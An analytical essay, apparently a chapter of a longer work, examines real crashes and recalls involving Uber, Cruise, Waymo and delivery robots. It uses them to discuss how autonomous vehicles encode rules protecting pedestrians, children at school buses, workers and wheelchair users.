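The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. One test operator sat at the wheel. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night, under street lights, when the 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The operator had a television show streaming on her phone and looked down until about a second before the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified the woman.

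| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
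| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining its past positions with a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving along the next lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

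NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report by its investigators, states that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. According to the more precise final NTSB report, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk, but it might still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their speed. A correct classification would therefore have helped only if it had lasted. Crossing at this spot was also foreseeable, because the median contained a brick path that looked like a walkway, near signs that told people not to cross.

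Uber's software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, but it did not brake. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay in emergencies to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over. An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually.

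The speeds in the NTSB table imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the software recognised the emergency. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the software limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and would have hit her at about 35 mph even without the delay. Uber later raised this limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

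A ban on hitting people could not have protected the pedestrian, because Uber's software never classified her as a person. Until the last 1.5 seconds, a ban on hitting any obstacle would not have helped either, because the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path. Once it predicted this correctly, the fallback was an operator who was not watching the road. The NTSB also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and rarely checking whether the remaining one was paying attention.

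The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between their commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems, removed the delay, made the software keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. Uber told the NTSB that its updated software, run on the sensor data from the crash, classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was the company's own test on a scene its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other unusual pedestrians.

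### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) filed a report with California's utilities regulator that includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from that report and drew safety lessons that were outside the report's scope.

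The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal as the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan came through the intersection side by side. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first, and during the 2.6 seconds she was in it, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or otherwise protect the pedestrian. A ban on collisions permits the acceleration as long as the prediction is right, but a rule about conduct, such as a duty to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk, would have forbidden it.

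Oncoming traffic then blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for one. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, carried her briefly on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

She entered the lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, when it was 21.5 feet away and travelling at 18.4 mph. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had responded at once. This is plausible because stopping in that distance requires braking at about 5 m/s², or 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. But the software had been losing track of her since the first collision. It issued the braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

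The car braked only because its software detected "occupied space" ahead and treated it as possibly containing a vulnerable road user. Koopman lists this presumption among the things that went right, but it took effect only when something was already directly in front of the car. The software had tracked this pedestrian for more than half a minute, and the car was close by when another vehicle hit her, so there was good reason to presume a person was in the road even after the software lost track of her.

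The dragging resulted from the car's fallback behavior after the collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that a subsystem determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car's body hid all of the woman except her raised leg from the lidar sensors. The subsystem registered her as having been beside the car, classified the crash as a side impact and selected the pullover.

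The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second before moving off with the woman underneath. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote-assistance workers connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move.

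Cruise had a reason to want its cars out of the way. Koopman mentions earlier conflicts with the city over cars that obstructed emergency crews and traffic. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a stationary car blocks a lane. But a car that moves when it should have stayed put can crush somebody, which is far worse than delaying traffic by stopping unnecessarily. After any collision with a person whom the sensors can no longer find, the fallback should be to stay still. The recall covered 950 software units, and Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the update.

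Exponent's analysis for Cruise found no evidence of a sensor or computer failure, or of a software fault that could have contributed. The car behaved as its designers had specified, but they had not specified what it should do when its sensors lost track of a person underneath it.

### Poles, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo taxi on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole as it pulled over in an alley. The car's perception was not the problem. The Robot Report gives the speed as 8 mph. Nobody was hurt.

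According to *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash*, a 2024 blog post by Koopman, the car had detected the pole and classified it correctly. The post quotes Waymo's explanation that the perception system had assigned the pole a low damage score. The pole also stood in the car's intended path, and nothing nearby would have made the car steer away.

Waymo has not published how its planner uses the damage score, but the score presumably keeps the car from braking for harmless things such as empty bags. Gerdes and Thornton's third rule forbids the car to hit any object unless this is necessary to spare a person or another vehicle. Neither exception applied when the car hit the pole while pulling over in Phoenix. A planner that follows their rule would have avoided the pole however low its score, provided that the pole counted as an object, whereas a planner that weighs damage against other goals can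 hit a pole it has recognised if somebody has set the score too low.

Waymo's explanation may also show why the error had gone unnoticed. Utility poles usually stand behind a kerb, which cars avoid anyway, but the poles in this alley were level with the road and had no kerb. A wrong priority can stay hidden for millions of miles while another feature of the street keeps cars away from the object.

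Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes two remedies: a software update that improves the response to poles and similar permanent objects, and better maps. Koopman regards the map change as a workaround because the map was correct, as the whole surface of the alley was drivable apart from the poles. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2024), lists 672 affected units.

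A second recall concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) states that none of them injured anyone and that the problem affected software older than the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so these collisions are weak evidence of how it ranked objects. The software may have given a chain too low a score, as it did the pole. Or the sensors may have registered the chain too late, since it is thin, like the canes that research detectors often miss. These explanations call for different repairs, because changing the ranking would not help the car avoid a chain it has not detected.

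### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The established facts come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account released on 3 March. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school, turned left and driven north at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The taxi braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The taxi stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane until remote assistance had called the emergency services and directed it to the kerb.

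The preliminary account gives no impact speed or cause. The familiar figures come from a Waymo statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

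The model was peer-reviewed, but it may be that no one outside Waymo has checked how the company applied it to this crash. The claim is still plausible. If the car and the human both brake at 7 m/s², the car needs to start braking only about 0.3 seconds sooner to hit the child at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. A computer could believably react that much faster. The difference in speed matters a great deal to a child, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

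The comparison leaves out the choice of approach speed. It places the imagined driver in the same situation, already travelling at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might have been going more slowly. Braking over a given distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed, whatever the initial speed. If Waymo's figures are right, a car that braked at the same point and just as hard would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed up to

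$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. If the car had still been driving at 15 mph, it probably would not have hit her.

As with the row of parked vans, a ban on hitting children would have had to work by limiting the car's speed as it approached. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's own investigation, states that the agency is examining a similar question, whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around it. It also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It reports that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters because a row of double-parked cars outside a school is a stronger warning than a queue that passengers are getting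 out.

### Animals

Waymo's cars do not appear to treat animals as a protected class. David Margines, a director of product management at the company, described its approach to the Wall Street Journal in 2024. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) reports that the cars try to avoid large animals to reduce the risk of injury to people. For small animals such as chipmunks and birds, Margines said that the software accounts for the danger of braking or swerving. He gave no rule for medium-sized animals or pets.

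Like Rule 7 of the German Ethics Commission, this approach puts human safety first. The philosopher Peter Singer told Berk that the aim should be to minimise harm to all animals, including humans. He worried that programmers would favour humans and their companion animals, but he preferred that compromise to ignoring nonhuman animals altogether.

Two pets died in San Francisco in 2025 after Waymo cars hit them. On 27 October a car killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop on 16th Street. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away from a stop. Surveillance video that the New York Times later obtained shows a woman crouching beside the stationary car, trying to get the cat out, shortly before the car drove off. At the end of November another Waymo hit a small unleashed dog, and its owners reportedly had it put down.

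Margines's argument about dangerous braking may apply to the dog, depending on what was behind the car. It does not apply to the cat, KitKat, because a parked car can stay parked without endangering anybody. A rule that puts people above animals would not have justified sacrificing KitKat. The car lacked the information that something alive was underneath it, as the Cruise car had with the woman. In either case, the software could have kept a record that something had gone under the car and not come out, or treated a person crouching at the wheel as a reason to stay still.

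### Delivery robots

Pavement delivery robots are small and slow, so they can usually avoid hitting people by stopping, but a stopped robot can endanger wheelchair users by blocking their way. Emily Ackerman, then a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote in Bloomberg's CityLab in 2019 that a Starship robot had blocked the kerb ramp while she was crossing a busy street in her wheelchair. The traffic light was about to change, and she had to force her chair up the kerb beside the ramp. The university temporarily suspended the robots' trial.

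A robot that stops on a kerb ramp obeys a rule against hitting people but still obstructs the ramp. A planner that freezes whenever someone comes near will cause this kind of obstruction. The rule would need to forbid a second effect, such as blocking the only step-free route, and include a fallback that moves the robot off a ramp before it stops. Kerb ramps don't move, so developers can map them, which makes this easier to program.

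In September 2025, a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood filmed a Serve Robotics robot as it moved across his path and stopped, and his scooter ran into it. Gerdes and Thornton's duty not to initiate a collision fits this case better than a rule that only forbids the robot from driving into people, because a robot can initiate a collision by stopping in front of somebody who cannot easily step aside.

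A robot that stops at the edge of the pavement instead of the middle can leave enough room for people to pass. A robot 60 centimetres wide that stops in the middle of a pavement 1.5 metres wide leaves 45 centimetres on each side, too narrow for almost any wheelchair. Stopping against one edge leaves 90 centimetres, enough for most wheelchairs. These two incidents don't show how often such encounters happen, and one is known mainly from the account of the person involved. But they show that stopping can harm the people the rule is meant to protect, even though it seems the safest fallback for a slow robot.

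### What fleet injury rates show

Crash investigations cover only cases where something went wrong, so researchers cannot use them to work out how often crashes happen. Instead, they compare a fleet's injuries per mile with those of human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They used the crash rate of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas as a benchmark, and raised it to account for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark.

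The 92% reduction is too large to dismiss, even though Waymo's own researchers reported it. The journal had the study reviewed, and the underlying crash reports go to NHTSA. The adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate, but the benchmark would have to be several times too high to cancel the reduction. There is much less evidence on deaths. American driving results in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would produce less than one death of any kind, and pedestrians are a minority of those killed.

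A low injury rate still does not show that a fleet keeps a rule against hitting pedestrians. The average can hide a group of people whom the cars handle badly. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of the pedestrian injuries that human drivers cause. A fleet injures them five times as often as human drivers do, but injures everyone else 90% less often. Its overall rate is then

$$0.99\times 0.1+0.01\times 5\approx 0.15$$

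of the human rate, a reduction of 85%. The headline figure would look excellent while the fleet was far more dangerous than human drivers for some of the people who most need protection. Detecting this requires separate counts for each protected class, and for small classes even tens of millions of miles may contain too few crashes.

Defects can also stay hidden until particular circumstances expose them. By Cruise's count, the San Francisco crash was the first in which one of its cars injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Even with no such injuries in five million miles, the true rate could be as high as one every 1.7 million miles, at 95% confidence. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. That record would not have revealed that the software discarded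 a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her.

One terrible crash does not show that a whole fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. If human drivers would injure pedestrians in 50 crashes over some distance, a fleet with 92% fewer such crashes would still injure pedestrians in four. Each of those four would break an absolute rule against hitting people and could make national news, but human drivers covering the same distance would injure many more pedestrians.

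A single breach can still justify grounding every car, because all of them run the same software. Cruise estimated that all 950 recalled units had the defect that led its car to drag the woman, whereas one human driver's mistake at a crossing is weak evidence about other drivers. The risk also depends on how often the circumstances recur. If a dangerous situation arises once in ten million miles and the software always fails in it, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will have such a crash about every ten weeks. Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to estimate how often this would happen with its own defect. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California had suspended its permit.

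All these numbers also depend on what companies disclose. More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October, according to the investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections disrupted three of the meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The investigators did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead. A regulator who recorded only the first impact would have counted the right number of injured pedestrians but missed the dragging, which was the most important failure.

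Finding out whether a fleet follows a rule requires counting how often the rule applied and how often the cars broke it, including when nobody was hurt. A driverless taxi that passes a school bus that is loading children breaks the rule, but if it hits no one, the violation does not appear in injury statistics.

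## When the rule depends on a shared signal: school buses and other conventions

An American school bus is an ordinary vehicle until its driver stops, switches on flashing red lights and swings out the stop arm, a small stop sign on the left side of the bus. Traffic in both directions must then stop and wait until the driver turns off the lights and folds the arm in, though many states exempt oncoming traffic on divided roads. The bus gains and loses this protection at every stop, so a driverless car has to keep track of the signal as well as recognise the bus.

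### What a protective sign needs

A sign that switches protection on and off has to meet five requirements:

- It needs a public meaning, which includes when the duty ends. Texas law, for example, forbids drivers to pass a school bus that is showing its signals, even if they have stopped first.
- It must be visible from every direction of approach, early enough for a vehicle to stop.
- People must show it whenever the protection applies and at no other time. A bus driver who leaves the arm out during a break gives other drivers a reason to ignore it.
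- Everyone has to read it in the same way. A child who sees one car stop may walk out in front of another that does not.
- It must be hard to fake, or at least hard to fake without being caught.

Some of these requirements conflict. The plain design that makes a red octagon easy to recognise from a distance also makes it easy to copy, for example onto a T-shirt.

Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a stop sign on a school bus does not mean the same as one on a post. A driver can stop at a sign on a post, check and drive on, but has to stay stopped for the bus. Software that applied the rule for posts to buses would stop correctly, then break the law by driving on a few seconds later.

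### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi came out of a side street in Atlanta, on the right of a school bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, turned left and drove away along the bus's left side. Its path took it close to the children getting off and past both the stop arm and the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them.

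The car may have failed to sense the stop arm at first, because the bus stood between them. But the crossing control arm and the children were on the car's side of the bus, and either was a reason to wait. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Austin had better records, because cameras on its school buses film vehicles that pass illegally. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo on 24 November and cited a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 incidents (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Topka asked whether Waymo would stop driving while children travel to and from school, as the district had requested. Waymo refused, saying that its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software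 recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in one of the 19 incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, but this does not show that the cars behaved better there, because, as Koopman notes, someone in Atlanta had to see a violation as it happened for it to be recorded.

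### A competing rule about making way

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025 because its cars had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its signals on, and then set off again before the signals ended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a competing rule rather than to the sensors. It had programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", a category that includes public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, its software sometimes classified the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

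The trouble began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The rule about making way was already in place. A planner that weighs rules against each other can fail in this way even if nobody changes the rules.

Suppose the penalty for passing a loading school bus is 30 points, and the penalty for holding up a priority vehicle is 50 points multiplied by the estimated probability that the car is holding one up. If the old software estimates that probability at 10%, the penalty for waiting is 5 points and the car waits. If the new software estimates it at 70%, the penalty for waiting is 35 points and the car drives past the bus.

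Waymo has not published how its planner represents these rules, but it says its updated software no longer prioritizes making way over staying stopped for a school bus. In a rulebook like nuTonomy's, the duty to stay stopped would rank above the duty to make way. A car might then block an ambulance until the children have boarded, but the wait is usually short, and the ambulance's driver can see the children too.

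The August release also shows why a developer has to retest a prohibition after changing seemingly unrelated software. Koopman, writing before the cause was widely discussed, argued that if the failures were new, Waymo's many safe miles were weak evidence of safety around school buses, because different software had driven those miles. The filing confirms that this fault was new.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident. The filing doesn't name a city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph instead of stopping, so the two may be different events. Waymo decided on a special update on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo reported no collisions.

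The filing links 12 citations to the fault. Austin alone had counted 20 from the start of the school year to 1 December, according to a CBS News report quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. If both counts are right, Waymo did not attribute at least eight of the Austin citations to the competing rule. Some may have come after the update, but others may have had a cause it did not address.

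Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the district's complaint that five violations followed a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars ran the old software until 17 November. The violations in December and January are much stronger evidence, because every car had the update by then.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

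NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of these later incidents. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no barrier separating opposing traffic. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out.

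An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went past in the lane beside it. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles had passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

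The car responded correctly until a human agent gave it the wrong answer. Its sensors had detected enough to make it stop, but its software was too uncertain to answer the question itself. NTSB has not determined why the agent was wrong. The wording of the question may have contributed, because the agent was asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could apply to either.

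The other drivers also broke the rule, which could have made things worse. If the software or the agent took passing traffic as evidence about the signals, the four cars that had already gone by would have wrongly suggested that the signals were off. The Waymo's stop also gave little protection while others kept driving, because a child crossing from the bus to the far pavement would have come out from in front of the stationary Waymo into the lane that the fourth driver used.

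A single "No" should rarely be enough to move a car that has good reason to wait. Suppose the software thinks there is a 90% chance that the signals are on, and remote agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.98}\approx 0.16$$

or 16%. If the software began at 99%, the chance is still 67% after the "No". Waiting costs perhaps half a minute, so the car should stay where it is in both cases. A second agent would add little if both watched the same unclear video, because they would often make the same mistake.

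Koopman argued after the 2023 Cruise crash that the car should have needed a remote worker's permission to move. The Austin incident is consistent with that argument, but it shows that permission should not be enough on its own. A car could require both a person's permission and clear evidence from its own sensors, so that a wrong answer from the person could not cancel a stop by itself. The car would then sometimes get stuck, for example behind a parked bus whose driver has left the arm out, and somebody would have to spend longer examining the scene remotely or drive out to the car.

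NHTSA had identified the issue before the incident. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and what criteria the software or a remote agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number that no public count of violations includes.

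### Whether the fix worked

Education Week (2026) reported a total of 23 incidents in Austin by late January. One, on 14 January, involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA said it opened the query because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post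 based on the filing, says the total number of incidents is not public.

A majority of incidents after the update means the problem continued, but the update may still have helped. The fault existed for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the period afterwards included about 35 weeks of school. If, for example, 20 incidents came before and 30 after, 60% would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. Waymo's fleet may also have met more buses as it grew.

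NHTSA's claim that most incidents came after the fix suggests that the public counts are incomplete. Austin had already listed 19 incidents in November 2025 and had only four more by late January. For the claim to be true, NHTSA must have counted many incidents missing from the Austin figures, from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is consistent with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. The lack of citations is modest evidence of improvement, because those seven months included the summer holidays and a citation requires a camera or a witness. The number of violations per encounter with a loading bus would be a better measure, and Waymo could publish it.

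The absence of collisions is also limited evidence that the passes were safe. If the cars had illegally passed 40 buses without hitting anyone, the true risk of a collision could still be as high as 7% per pass, at 95% confidence. Waymo said in its filing that the cars remained fully able to detect people and avoid collisions during the violations, so they still had a rule against hitting people. But a child who trusts the stop arm may run into the road too late for any car to stop, which is why the law requires traffic to wait.

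Koopman wrote his criticism before the recall query. He counted two failed fixes and estimated that Waymo's record on school buses was "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers' record, although Waymo says its cars were better. He calls the estimate back-of-the-envelope and does not show the calculation, so it should not carry much weight. Human drivers also do not set a high standard, as five of them passed one bus on East Oltorf Street.

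His argument about withdrawing the cars is stronger. A human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, but Waymo faced no visible consequence from state regulators. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking services to keep the cars away from buses. Either measure would have protected children while engineers looked for the cause.

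### Police officers, cones and dark traffic lights

School bus signals are at least standard equipment, but police officers directing traffic by hand use gestures that vary from person to person, and each instruction lasts until the officer changes it.

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at an intersection because an officer had signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises Waymo's filing. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, explains that the software had read the gesture correctly but did not retain the command once the officer was out of view.

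The car had in effect treated losing sight of the officer as permission to go. A safer rule would keep the last command in force until the officer waves the car on or the sensors confirm that nobody is directing traffic any more. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

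The line of cones that closes a motorway lane is another convention, and it protects the workers behind it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones around Phoenix six times in April 2026, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the work zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second would be a conflict between rules, as with the school buses.

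After that recall, Rivers reports, Waymo cars entered closed lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. On 6 November a car also tried to overtake highway patrol officers running a traffic break, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, did not know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one in California, but he saw police lights swerving ahead and stayed back. A car could also stay back by default when it detects police lights swerving ahead, without knowing what a traffic break is.

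California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways in other states too. A school district in Austin had asked for a much smaller restriction but had no power to impose it, and the cars kept driving there during school hours.

A traffic light that has lost power is harder to read because the signal is the absence of light, and an autonomous car has to distinguish a dead lamp from a working one that its camera has failed to read. In California, drivers must treat a dead light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. This works only if drivers do take turns, and many do not in a blackout.

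On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo taxis stalled in the streets. Waymo said its cars are designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote assistance, and so many arrived at once that the answers came late. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. These figures need checking, because the same article gets details of the January school bus incident wrong.

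Remote assistance works for a large fleet only when few cars need it at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 agents and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the agents can answer 2,400 questions an hour. If each car asks one question an hour, the agents are busy less than half the time. In a blackout, each car might reach a traffic light that is out, and need help, after every six minutes of driving. The agents could then keep only about 240 cars moving at a time, while the other 760 wait at intersections for a reply.

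The car at the school bus in Austin needed a correct answer and could have waited longer for it without causing harm. At a traffic light that had lost power, a delayed answer was dangerous because a stationary car can block an ambulance. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce the number of questions the cars ask, but it also removes a human check when other drivers are behaving unpredictably.

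### Faked signs and the red cross

If a car reliably obeys protective signs, anyone can use them to stop it. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel immobilised driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In a widely shared video, a man appears to stop a Waymo by standing beside the road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign.

A map can help with the stop sign on the T-shirt, because the car can check whether a stop sign belongs there. But road crews put up temporary signs that are on no map, and a car that ignored those would endanger the crews. People can also stop a car without any sign. In 2024 two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The car followed its rule against hitting people, as intended, and the men used that to trap her. The remedy is a quick way to call for help, since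 the car shouldn't drive forward to test whether the men would move.

Hogan asks what a car should do if a person who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. This fake signal is more dangerous than the T-shirt because it removes a protection instead of adding one. A sensible policy would have the car obey an unverified signal to stop, at least on city streets, but require better evidence before it obeys a signal to go. On a motorway, where an unexpected stop can cause a crash, the car should also do some checking before it obeys a signal to stop.

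Armed forces have dealt with faked protective signs for much longer. Fighters may paint a red cross on a vehicle full of ammunition, and faking protected status in order to kill or capture an enemy is a war crime called perfidy. For their MinAI suppressor, Galliott and Scholz propose letting targeting staff overrule a sign they have already judged fake, and logging the decision.

This answer is hard to transfer to roads. Targeting staff can study a site before an attack, but a car meets a sign without warning, and a remote agent may have only seconds to judge it. Being fooled also does less harm on the road. A false red cross may let an enemy fighter survive and kill somebody, while a false stop sign on a quiet street usually delays the car by a minute. A car can therefore treat doubtful signs as genuine more readily than a weapon can. The log is still worth copying, because a record of every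 decision to override a protective sign would let a company find out how often its remote agents get such decisions wrong.

Another approach is to make the sign harder to fake. Devitt and colleagues suggest combining AI with the Whiteflag protocol, a standard for sending messages about protected people and places in a conflict. A distributed ledger, a shared record that no participant can secretly alter, would store the messages. The International Committee of the Red Cross has worked separately on a digital emblem that would mark the computers of hospitals and aid organisations as protected from cyberattack.

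In 2023, Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich published a design for such an emblem, called ADEM. A protected organisation signs a digital statement with a secret key, and authorities such as governments endorse that key. An attacker's software can check the signature against the endorsement of an authority the attacker trusts. The check must not reveal that an attack is being planned, because otherwise attackers would avoid checking.

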